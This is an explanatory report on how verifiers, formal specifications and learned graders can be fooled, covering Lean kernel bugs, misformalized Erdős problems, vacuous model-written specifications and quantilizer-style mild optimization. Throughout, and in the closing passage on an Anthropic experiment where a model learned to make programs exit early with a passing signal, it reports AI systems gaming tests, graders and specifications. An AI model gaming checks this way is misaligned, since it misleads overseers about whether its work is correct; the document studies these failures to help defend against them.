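According to the declaration, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full, con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs, "relative to set theory", that they can't accept a false proof. The guarantee therefore holds if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. People also have to trust the program that checked the soundness proof, the compiler and the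 hardware.

### What a kernel's record is worth

Lean's official kernel has no complete proof of soundness. The case for trusting it rests on the attacks people have tried, the bugs they found and how quickly the developers fixed them.

The bugs found in 2026 are a good argument for AI-driven bug hunting, because Hulin and Selsam found and reported serious ones before anyone is known to have used them to pass off a false theorem. But a search that finds no bugs is only limited evidence that a kernel has none. Stérin's search found nothing in the official kernel in March, and four months later other people with newer models were finding proofs of False there. Reporting a bug also carries some risk. After Selsam reported the first of the September bugs, an OpenAI agent built two different exploits for it, and anyone still running an older version was exposed to them.

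Even so, a kernel is far harder to fool than a test suite. Small models write wrong programs that pass MBPP's three tests without special effort, whereas the known kernel exploits came from people who set out to find them. Most of these people used strong models and inputs that ordinary Lean code never produces. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. GPT-6 Astra's many failed attempts in FrontierMath Erdős are further evidence, since a proof of False would have let it pass every one.

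This is weaker evidence about training, where a model can learn an exploit without looking for one. If a proof that uses a bug passes even once, training makes similar proofs more likely. DeepSeek-Prover V2, for example, could have produced its false proofs without any intent to cheat.

Developers who train a model against a kernel can mix in statements they know to be false, as they can when measuring a verifier's error rate. A model that has learned a general exploit can pass on these only by using it, so a single accepted proof would reveal the bug. Rechecking proofs with a second kernel could miss the bug if the exploit worked on both.

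Developers can store every accepted proof and recheck them all whenever somebody fixes a kernel. This would remove false theorems from the results, but it wouldn't undo what the model had learned from being rewarded for them.

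## Proofs of the wrong statement

A kernel accepts a false theorem only if something in the trusted base is broken, but even when nothing is broken, it will accept a correct proof of a theorem that nobody wanted. A second kernel will accept the proof too, as will one that has been proved sound, because the fault is in the specification. Mathematicians who work with proof assistants call a formal statement that doesn't capture the intended one a misformalization. Software has the same problem when a program provably meets a specification that omits something its users need.

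### A sorting specification, clause by clause

If a programmer asks only for a list in ascending order, a routine that always returns an empty list meets the specification. The proof takes one line, because an empty list has no neighbouring items to compare. A proof about a real sorting routine has to follow the algorithm step by step, so a search that stops at the first accepted proof will probably find the empty-list routine first.

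The programmer could add that the output must be as long as the input, but a routine can then return the right number of zeros. If every output item must also occur in the input, the routine can repeat the smallest item, turning 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. If every input item must also occur in the output, the routine can still turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 1, 2. The specification is complete only when it requires each value to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. That requirement makes the other three additions unnecessary.

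Every correct sorting routine satisfies all of these versions, so checking correct code against them would not reveal which are weak. The programmer has to look for wrong outputs that the specification allows.

### Kinds of error

A program specification usually has two parts. The precondition P defines which inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition Q specifies how the output must relate to the input. A proof establishes that for every input x satisfying P, the output y satisfies Q(x, y). Errors can enter through either part, as these sorting specifications show.

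| Error | Faulty specification | What meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The output is in ascending order | A routine that returns the empty list |
| Vacuous | If the output is in ascending order, then it is in ascending order | Any program |
| Contradictory assumptions | For every list with fewer than zero items, the output is sorted | Any program |
| Missing property | The output has the same records, ordered by surname | A routine that shuffles people who share a surname, although users wanted them kept in their old order |
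| Misread convention | Words are in ascending order of their character codes | A routine that puts "Zebra" before "apple", because capital letters have lower codes |

A specification can also be too strong. If a sorting specification requires each item to be strictly larger than the one before, no routine can satisfy it on a list that contains the same number twice. The only harm is a failed search, as with an incomplete verifier.

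Misstatements cause more trouble in mathematics, because solvers often get credit for disproving a conjecture as well as for proving it. Suppose somebody states the Collatz conjecture in Lean for all natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and halving 0 gives 0 forever, so the statement has a trivial disproof that does not settle the original conjecture about positive integers.

Many such errors come from conditions that mathematicians leave unstated. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an audit of Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of Lean statements. One statement about four-dimensional spheres omitted the condition that any two points can be separated, so it included spaces without this property that would refute the formal statement but not the conjecture. The Lean version of Erdős problem 507, which is about the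 smallest triangle formed by three of a set of points, allowed negative areas and triangles that used the same point twice.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on the collection, sorts misformalizations by where the fault arose. The formalizer may have mistranslated a clear statement, or the informal statement may have left out details or been wrong. Of 291 errors that contributors had fixed, at least 83 percent were mistranslations. Formalizing a problem can also improve the original. Repeated attempts at Erdős problem 978 showed that the question needed several extra conditions, including that a certain number is not a power of two.

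### Aletheia and 700 open problems

In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on the company's Gemini models, on the 700 problems then marked "open" in Bloom's online catalogue of Erdős problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to its answers. Aletheia's own verifier, which reads ordinary mathematical prose, passed 212 of them as possibly correct. Human mathematicians marked 12 of those as ambiguous, often because the question was open-ended, and gave a definite grade to the other 200:

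| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

No kernel checked any of these answers, so the table doesn't measure how often formal proofs go wrong. A kernel would have rejected flawed arguments, including most of the 137, and saved the mathematicians much of their work. It would have accepted the 50, whose arguments were correct, if somebody had formalized the questions the way Aletheia read them.

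Most of the misreadings came from notation and definitions. The researchers hadn't given Aletheia the conventions listed on Bloom's site, so it often used a different but legitimate meaning of a technical term. For example, "convolution" can mean combining the values of two functions at pairs of numbers with a given sum or a given product. Many, but not all, of the resulting questions had trivial answers.

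Other errors were in the written questions. Aletheia found a correct and nontrivial solution to problem 75 as the website stated it, but outside experts then explained that this wasn't the intended problem. The website had accurately copied the wording from one of Erdős's papers, where Erdős had misstated the problem. Nobody could have found this error by comparing the website, or a Lean statement based on it, with the paper.

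Feng and colleagues write that the longest and hardest part of the work was establishing whether the correct answers addressed the intended problems and whether they were new. Nine of the 13 already had solutions in the literature. Likewise, the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a proof assistant's acceptance of a proof doesn't show that the theorem is new or that its formal statement matches the intended one.

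### Lean proofs of Erdős problems

On November 30, 2025, news spread that Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean without human help. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom then explained that the problem exists in two versions. Erdős and three colleagues posed the harder one in a 1996 paper, and two problem collections from 1997 contain an easier one under Erdős's name alone. Aristotle had proved the easier version, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one.

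Bloom accepted the proof as a correct solution to a question that Erdős had asked in at least one place. He speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the harder problem in the collections. The proof was short and, in Bloom's view, about as hard as a competition problem. He doubted that anyone had thought seriously about the easier version before.

The Lean statement also had its own error, an unintended extra assumption, which weakened the theorem by limiting it to cases where the assumption holds. According to *Formal Conjectures*, Aristotle's proof didn't use the assumption, so mathematicians could delete it and keep the proof. The kernel would also have accepted a proof that relied on it.

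This difficulty arose in several forms when a DeepMind agent resolved nine formal statements of Erdős problems. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that experts on their team confirmed after each success that the Lean statement captured the conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom, however, count only four problems as unambiguously settled. Both can be true because a Lean statement can faithfully express one part or variant of a problem. The agent settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and a variant of problem 138 that Erdős had also posed, so both problems remain open. For problem 26, one of the four settled, the agent disproved a weaker variant, which is a stronger result than disproving the original.

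The agent's proofs drew attention to an ambiguity in the original wording of Problems 125 and 741. Both use the word "density", meaning the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. The share among the first N numbers may never settle on one value as N grows. Such a set has a lower and an upper density but no exact density, so under the exact reading it does not have positive density. After the agent found proofs for the exact reading, the maintainers changed one question to "lower density" and part of the other to "upper density". The agent resolved the amended versions as well.

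Tsoukalas and colleagues had an easier time with problem 57 on a list by Ben Green, because they could ask him what he meant. The problem asks whether two families of functions are the same. The agent first solved it for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that the counterexample works.

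### Why search finds the flawed statements

A few flawed statements in a large collection can account for most of a system's successes, because a flawed statement is often much easier to prove or disprove than the real problem. Suppose a collection has 1,000 statements, and mistakes have made 50 of them easy. A system that solves 60 percent of those 50 and 2 percent of the other 950 solves 30 flawed statements and 19 others. The flawed statements make up 5 percent of the collection but 61 percent of what the system solves.

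In general, if a share f of the statements is accidentally easy, and the system solves those with probability a and the rest with probability b, the flawed share of its successes is

fa / (fa + (1 − f)b).

The share of successes that are misleading rises as b falls, that is, as the genuine problems get harder. A system that solved 90 percent of the 50 easy, flawed statements and 20 percent of the 950 others would have 45 misleading successes and 190 genuine ones, so only 19 percent of its successes would be misleading. Errors that an unsound verifier accepts also make up a larger share of successes when the genuine problems are harder, but making the verifier sounder would not reduce the share of wrong statements.

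The measured results fit this account, although nobody knows f for any real collection. About 79 percent of Aletheia's correct answers answered unintended questions. DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof and similar systems on Formal Conjectures, and according to the paper, the resulting proofs and disproofs mainly reveal misformalizations.

Letting the optimizer influence the statement makes matters worse. Suppose each formalization of a problem has a 5 percent chance of being accidentally easy. A system that can try ten formalizations and keep whichever one it can prove has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one easy version. Nobody can check whether a formalization matches the intention, so choosing among formalizations this way is optimizing against a proxy. Under the rule, people should settle the statement before the search starts and review any later change as a new statement.

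Mathematicians have benefited from having statements ready in advance. In 2026, people announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed, and a solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a certain kind of geometric structure. Formal Conjectures already contained statements of both problems, and formal proofs of those statements confirmed the results. The statements could still have been wrong, but nobody had adjusted them to suit the proofs.

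### Specifications written by language models

Most software has no formal specification, so developers have begun asking language models to write one. The model may then write the program, the specification and the proof, and it can satisfy the verifier with a specification that places few requirements on the program.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method for generating verified code in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the samples. But 94.7 percent of the accepted samples contained no postcondition, so the verifier had proved properties such as termination and nothing general about whether the program's result was right. Only 1.9 percent tied the proof to a property defined in a separate specification.

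The programs may still have been good, since 92.6 percent of the samples passed HumanEval's basic tests. The model may also have written weak specifications because it followed the example in the method's prompt, which has no postcondition, rather than to get them accepted. Vempaty and colleagues also warn that a useful postcondition written inside the program would fail their test for a separate specification. Still, the experiment shows that "99 percent verified" can mean almost nothing about correctness.

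Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, but the specification can still be too weak. They give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification, called MaxCorrect, requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

On one set of Rust problems, 229 of the system's 1,545 fully verified programs (15 percent) failed hidden tests, as did 124 of 1,080 (11 percent) on another set. Weak specifications could have caused these failures, but so could faulty translation from Dafny to Rust or mistakes in the tests. Of the 1,316 programs in the first set that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41 percent) had specifications that also passed a separate set of checks. A weak specification does no visible harm when the program is correct, so developers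 may not notice it until it lets a wrong program through.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs from programming contests, 500 correct and 903 incorrect. Three language models each got the contest's task description and one program at a time, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal specification. A verifier then checked the program against the specification. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the share of accepted programs that would be wrong if half of all submitted programs were wrong.

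| Model | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 | 83 of 903 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 500 | 69 of 903 | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 | 33 of 903 | 13% |

The verifier made no error in any of these cases. Some of the specifications were too weak to exclude the bug, but with all three models, more of them described what the faulty program did instead of what the task required. For example, one task is to compute the number of cells in a diamond-shaped figure of size n, which is 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was shown only a correct program for this task, it wrote a specification that repeated the formula, and the verifier immediately proved that the program met it. A specification copied from a program with a wrong formula would have passed just as easily.

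A rejection wasn't very informative either. The verifier rejected most of the incorrect programs, but only about a quarter of them had specifications that Wang and colleagues classified as faithful. The others failed for reasons such as syntax errors or wrong specifications. Letting the models revise their specifications in response to the verifier helped overall, but GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications for incorrect programs peaked after one revision and then fell. Continued repair may move a specification towards the code it is supposed to check. Wang and colleagues classified the specifications by running tests, which agreed only moderately with human judgment. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so current systems may do better.

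### What the proofs about lean-zip leave out

Sometimes the formal statement is what its writers intended but covers only part of the program. Ten AI agents working without supervision wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used zlib compression library, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original.

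On its own, this theorem would also hold for a program that "compresses" data by leaving it unchanged. The lean-zip proofs are much stronger because they also cover the compression format, but they still don't cover the whole program.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author gave a Claude agent the program with the theorems and documentation removed, so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. The agent ran the program on about 106 million automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

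One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archive headers, about which nobody had proved any theorems. The header of a 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The program tries to reserve that much memory without checking the size and crashes, so anyone able to send it such a file can shut it down. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the size of the file.

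The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which is part of the trusted base. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. The runtime stores this sum as a number below 2^64, so when n is 2^64 − 1 the sum wraps round to 23 and the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program may then write far more data than fits. This bug affected every version of Lean at the time, and a fix was pending.

Developers need to know which parts of a program its theorems cover, as well as whether the theorems are true, because an untrusted optimizer could deliberately put a flaw in an uncovered part, such as the archive reader.

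### Testing a specification with examples

Nobody can prove that a specification matches what people want, because what they want isn't a formal object, but it is possible to look for mismatches. The simplest method is to test the specification on examples of good and bad results and see whether it accepts the good ones and rejects the bad ones.

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested specifications that language models wrote for HumanEval. Each problem had an average of 756 correct input-output pairs. To get wrong pairs, the researchers made small changes to a correct program, such as replacing one operator with another, and kept ten pairs for which the changed program gave a different output. A specification passed if a language model could prove in Rocq that it accepts every correct pair and could not prove that it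 accepts any wrong one.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best result, with 46 of 164 specifications (28 percent) passing. Some of the others may have been correct, since a specification also fails if the model can't find a proof for a correct pair. Even with specifications that human experts had written and reviewed, the best model could prove all the correct pairs for only 50 of the 164 problems. The low score therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs at least as much as the quality of the specifications.

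Mutated programs also tend to make small mistakes. A slightly altered sorting routine is more likely to put two items in the wrong order than to return an empty list for every input. A specification could reject all ten wrong pairs and still accept an absurd program, so developers should add their own extreme cases, such as empty, constant and unchanged outputs.

Examples must also test the precondition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately wrote a specification whose precondition excluded every input the program had to handle. Its postcondition accepted all the correct outputs and rejected all the wrong ones, so it scored perfectly on the usual tests. Yet any program would have met the specification for those inputs. Testing whether the precondition admitted the required inputs exposed the fault. For a mathematical statement, the equivalent test is to prove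 that at least one object satisfies all the assumptions.

### Proving consequences and attempting disproofs

People can also prove that a statement has the consequences it should have. A complete sorting specification implies that the only allowed output for 2, 2, 1 is 1, 2, 2. This can't be proved from any of the weaker versions, because they allow other outputs. Formal Conjectures includes 2,144 test statements of this kind, along with 608 supporting results about its definitions. It also includes solved versions of open problems. For instance, mathematicians know Hadamard matrices of every order that is a multiple of 4 up to 664, so if an AI system disproved one of those cases, the definition would have to be wrong.

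Tsoukalas and colleagues used such tests when they had a language model formalize 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Before attempting a conjecture, their agent had to prove that the formal definition gives the first few terms of the sequence correctly. This catches a wrong definition, but the formal conjecture can still misstate the claim about a correctly defined sequence. The researchers therefore also reviewed the results by hand, and report 44 proofs of conjectures that were correctly formalized and previously unproved.

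Trying to disprove a statement can reveal that it is false as written. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes formalizing part of statistical learning theory in Lean, reports three false goals that the AI system working on them failed to catch in several rounds of review. The AI kept leaving gaps in its proofs and proposing increasingly drastic rewrites. A person finally showed that the goals were false by constructing counterexamples. One goal used a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve, which works if the curve only falls but not if it also rises. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and recheck it when proof attempts keep failing.

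Trying to disprove a statement can't reveal that it is too weak, since a weak statement is usually true. A proof that comes too easily is a warning sign that the statement may be too weak. Buzzard noticed how short the proof of problem 124 was and remarked that most interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions. A short proof is only a reason to recheck the statement, because some open problems are easy and have had little attention.

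### Comparing formalizations and reading them

Two people can formalize the same requirement independently and try to prove that each version implies the other. If they succeed, the kernel has certified that the versions are equivalent. A slip made by only one of them would have made that proof impossible. Nair and colleagues call such a proof one of the strongest signals of agreement, but note that the search for one often fails, and a failed search doesn't show that the versions differ. Two formalizers may also share a misreading or work from the same flawed source. For example, independent formalizations of Erdős problem 75 could have agreed perfectly while both repeating the flaw in his wording.

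Somebody who knows the subject still has to check what a formal proof establishes. This takes far less work than reading the proof, because they need to read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

Expert reviewers miss errors too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that people formalized in Lean and then reviewed. The researchers then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search the statements for misformalizations, and checked the findings themselves. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers fixed all of these problems before releasing the dataset, and nobody had found another by the time they wrote the paper.

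In the Annals project, the AI systems caught errors that human reviewers had missed, while in *AI4SLT* a person caught errors that an AI system had missed, so it makes sense to use both human and AI reviewers. The Annals audits also used strong models from two companies, which are less likely to miss the same errors than repeated reviews by one system.

The risk also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark built on the same 492 conjectures about integer sequences, points out that they mostly involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. A statement in a more abstract field may depend on a long chain of definitions, and a reader has to understand all of them to know what the theorem means.

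## Staying mild where there is no good check

Where no good check exists, developers following the rule generate a moderate number of outputs, use a proxy to discard the weak ones, and stop. The proxy is usually a learned grader or a rubric (a list of criteria that a language model applies to each answer). The rule doesn't define "moderate", so one company might pick the best of 16 answers and another the best of 16,000, and both could say they were optimizing mildly.

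### Letting reliability set the limit

Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that developers estimate how reliable the proxy is on ordinary outputs and use that estimate to set how hard the system may optimize. His method uses a quantilizer and calculates its slice q from a generalization bound, which is an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases of the same kind.

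Taylor had already worked out a simple case. Suppose the proxy score and the true value both run from 0 to 1 and differ by at most k on average over the base distribution. In the worst case, every error is an overestimate and falls in the top slice. The slice contains only a fraction q of all outputs, so its average error can be as large as k/q. The expected true value of a random pick from the slice is therefore at least the slice's average score minus k/q. A thinner slice has a higher average score but a larger possible error.

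If ordinary scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2. The guaranteed true value is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest when q = √(2k).

| Average error of the proxy (k) | Best slice (q) | Average score in the slice | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
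| 0.0002 | 2% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With an average error of 0.02, a system that took the top 1 percent of outputs would get an average score of 0.995, but there would be no guarantee that any of those outputs were good. They could all be worthless, because together they would add only about 0.01 to the average error.

Gillen's own version is more general. His proxy assigns probabilities to a range of possible values for each option, and the bound limits how badly those probabilities can miss the true value on average. The system considers every set of true values consistent with the bound and chooses the mixture of options with the best worst case. The result is often a quantilizer. Sometimes the mixture also leaves out the highest-scoring options because their estimates are too uncertain.

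### How to learn the reliability

The simplest method is to draw a sample of ordinary outputs, get trustworthy evaluations of them and compare these with the proxy's scores. The average error in the sample may be too low by chance, so developers have to add a margin. For errors between 0 and 1, a standard inequality gives a margin of about 0.039 with 1,000 evaluations and 0.012 with 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. If the average error in the sample is 0.02, the guarantee in the example falls from 0.80 to 0.66 with 1,000 evaluations and to 0.75 with 10,000. Theoretical bounds derived without a separate sample can be much looser. Gillen cites a bound of about 16 percent on the error of a digit classifier whose estimated error is 1.8 percent.

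This method needs someone who can evaluate the outputs correctly. If the evaluators like flattery, a grader trained on their ratings will score it highly too, so the measured error will be low and the limit will be too loose.

The margin also depends on the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, a disaster scores no worse than a useless answer. If the worst outcome is 1,000 times as bad, the margin with 10,000 evaluations grows from 0.012 to about 12, and the guarantee becomes uninformative. A sample of that size would also probably miss a disaster that occurs once in a million outputs. The measurement goes out of date when users' requests change or developers update the model.

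Other methods for choosing a stopping point need similar information. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true reward has at most one peak as selection such as best-of-n gets stronger, and offers an algorithm for finding the peak. But the conditions that define the peak depend on the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that developers can stop before true reward declines if they have an upper limit on how far the proxy differs from it, though stopping early may lose some true reward.

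Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, measure reliability as a correlation. They build on *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which proposed a formal definition of reward hacking. The proxy has a correlation r with the true reward across everything that a reference policy, meaning some existing way of behaving, ordinarily does. Liu and colleagues train against the worst true reward that fits this correlation. They prove that the improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

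r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

Here m is the new policy's average proxy score, in standard deviations above the reference, and χ² measures how far its behaviour has moved. For a quantilizer, χ² equals 1/q − 1. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives these guarantees:

| Correlation (r) | Top half | Top tenth | Top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +0.28 | −0.06 | −3.62 |
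| 0.90 | +0.46 | +0.52 | −1.78 |
| 0.95 | +0.57 | +0.91 | −0.46 |
| 0.99 | +0.70 | +1.39 | +1.29 |

Even if a grader's correlation with the true reward is 0.9, choosing from its top 1% could leave users much worse off than ordinary behaviour. The guarantee also covers only things that the reference policy sometimes does. For anything else, the correlation provides no information, and the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. In experiments in five environments, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case results than the earlier method from *Correlated Proxies*.

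Kwa and colleagues think that if a proxy has heavy-tailed errors, training under a fixed cap on KL divergence will probably leave true quality no better than at the start. Once the average score is high, the model gains more by making its rare hacks more extreme than by hacking less often, even if it gives up some quality to stay under the cap.

### The bias that remains

Even a mild optimizer selects for overestimates. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Scores in the top tenth overstate quality by 1.24 on average, and those in the top thousandth by 2.38. Choosing 100 times less strictly therefore removes less than half of the bias.

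Critics of mild optimization worry that a very capable system could turn even a small bias into serious harm. Gillen accepts that some bias remains but expects it not to grow as proxies improve, because the limit on optimization loosens only when the proxy becomes more reliable. In the even-spread example, the largest possible average overestimate, k/q, is 0.10 when k is 0.02 and 0.05 when k is 0.005. This answers the worry as long as the measured reliability is right.

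On long tasks, the limit has to apply to the whole plan. If an agent chooses each of ten actions from the top tenth of its options, a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. Gillen suggests choosing the actions one at a time using probabilities calculated for complete plans, but these may be very hard to calculate.

Another objection is that nearly every way of restraining an optimizer is the best response to some worst case, so a proof that a method is optimal is useful only if its worst case resembles what people fear. Gillen's worst case, a proxy whose errors all lie among the outputs it scores highest, does resemble Goodhart's law. It doesn't cover an agent that builds a maximizer to do its work, and for that he tentatively suggests also penalizing plans that gain much more power than expected.

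### Splitting a mixed task

Most useful tasks have some parts that a program can check and others that it can't. Both halves of the rule can apply to the same task if the check acts as a hard constraint and the proxy ranks only the outputs that pass.

Suppose a pharmacy wants a leaflet for a medicine. A program can compare the dose table with the approved one, and a learned grader scores clarity from 0 to 1. One draft in 50 passes the program's check, so a system that writes 5,000 drafts gets about 100 that pass. Pharmacists have rated a separate sample of passing drafts, and the grader's average error is at most 0.02. If the grader's scores are evenly spread, choosing at random from the top-scoring 20 percent gives the best guarantee of true clarity. The system therefore returns a random one of the 20 highest-scoring drafts that passed. The returned leaflet has an expected score of about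 0.9 and an expected true clarity of at least about 0.8. Returning the top-scoring leaflet would raise the score to 0.99, but without any guarantee about true clarity.

The check makes any passing draft up to 50 times as likely, and the slice multiplies that by up to five, for a combined factor of up to 250. If one ordinary draft in 100,000 contains dangerous advice outside the dose table, at most one returned leaflet in 400 does. The pharmacy could lower this limit by having a program copy the approved table into every draft. Almost every draft would then pass, so the combined factor would fall to about five and the limit to about one leaflet in 20,000. When the checkable part can be done separately, finishing it first avoids putting extra pressure on the rest.

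The pharmacists have to rate passing drafts because the grader's errors may be concentrated in them. If the grader's average error over all drafts were 0.02, its average error on the 2 percent that pass could be as high as 1, which would make its scores on those drafts useless.

Adding the two scores would be simpler, but it would let a high grade make up for a failed check. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model from Alibaba that learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. A language model grades each prediction from 5 to 25, and for some predictions a program also awards 0 or 25. The developers weight the grade and the program's score nine to one, and call the program an objective anchor against reward hacking. A prediction that gets the top grade but fails the program's check therefore scores 22.5, while one that passes with a grade of 20 scores 20.5.

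*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also combines rubric scores with code checks for features such as length and keywords, but acknowledges that its fixed formula doesn't settle severe disagreements between the two. *V-Rubrics* (2026) comes closer to a hard constraint. Its reward gives partial credit for each criterion an answer meets, but a confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels both that credit and the credit for a correct final answer. But a language model decides whether the violation occurred, so the constraint is only as reliable as that model.

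### Deciding what counts as checkable

To apply the rule, developers first have to sort objectives by whether there is a good check on the results. Holding back on an objective that has a good check loses some quality, while pushing hard on one that doesn't applies the strongest pressure to a weak check. Suppose developers treat a language model that grades answers as a verifier, and it accepts one wrong answer in 20. If one attempt in 1,000 is right and they search until an answer passes, about 98 percent of the accepted answers will be wrong.

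The word "verifiable" is now used so broadly that developers can easily optimize hard where there is no good check. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a stage of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards whose 21 environments include formal proofs and code, but also chat, safety and complex instructions that the developers score with a rubric. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists chat, safety and "general model usability" under the same name. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) extends verifiable rewards from mathematics to general domains, and its training data include 18,955 general chat prompts for one version of the model. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) applies the word both to code, logic and instruction following, which rule-based programs check, and to science and mathematics, where a model judges the answers.

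Strict programs can reject correct answers, which gives developers a practical reason to replace them with models. In examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), one program rejected correct mathematical answers because of their punctuation, while OpenAI's o3 accepted answers that listed only some of the solutions. Switching from the program to the model makes the check more complete but less sound, meaning that it rejects fewer correct answers and accepts more wrong ones. Under strong optimization this usually makes the check worse, though it looks like an improvement to anyone who counts only wrongly rejected answers.

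A fallback can also weaken a check without its label changing. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a language model grades the answer whenever a rule-based check fails to run. Both kinds of check give a reward of 0 or 1, so the training algorithm treats them the same. If a model learned to write answers that crash the rule-based check, the weaker judge would grade those answers.

### Tests for a proposed check

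A designer can run several tests before allowing strong optimization:

- Write down why the check would reject a wrong output even if a hostile author had designed it to pass. Freivalds' check has such an argument, but a rubric doesn't.
- Run the search on tasks that have no right answer, such as false statements, and count what passes.
- Increase the search in steps, for example from one sample per task to 10, 100 and 1,000, and have people judge some of the chosen outputs without seeing the scores. If the scores keep rising but the judgments don't, the objective is a proxy.
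- Give accepted outputs to a stronger grader, or to the same grader with instructions to look for particular tricks.

If a check fails any of these tests, or nobody has had time to test it, the work it covers should be optimized only mildly until the check passes.

Regrading can reveal large errors. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that its judge gave high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. When the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims and quote supporting text, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. At one point in training, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks 41 percent of the time, so the scores did not distinguish them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fooled rubric graders with long evaluations of their own answers.

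A regrader related to the training judge can also make the problem look much smaller. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared a model before and after training on rubrics. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the model's coverage score rose by 5.5 points, but its score on physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, coverage rose by 17.7 points and the score on physicians' criteria fell by only 8.2.

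Designers can also look for ways to exploit a rubric before they use it. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of poor answers that earn full marks from rubrics written by language models, and uses adversarial testing to improve the rubrics. The improved rubric is a better proxy, but not a sound verifier. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards, but even it says that rubrics make training depend strongly on the quality of the verifier.

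### When one model learns both halves

Developers usually train one model both for tasks with a good check and for tasks without one, so hard training on proofs also changes the base distribution for advice. If they measured the grader's reliability on the earlier model's advice, they have to measure it again.

DeepSeek saw a mild form of this. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero entirely on programmatic rewards for mathematics, code and logic. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its reasoning became hard to read and switched between languages. For the next model, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

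In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported more worrying evidence from an experiment with coding environments from the company's real training process. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on the tests, through either additional training documents or the prompt. They then trained it on environments where cheating was possible, and it learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed.

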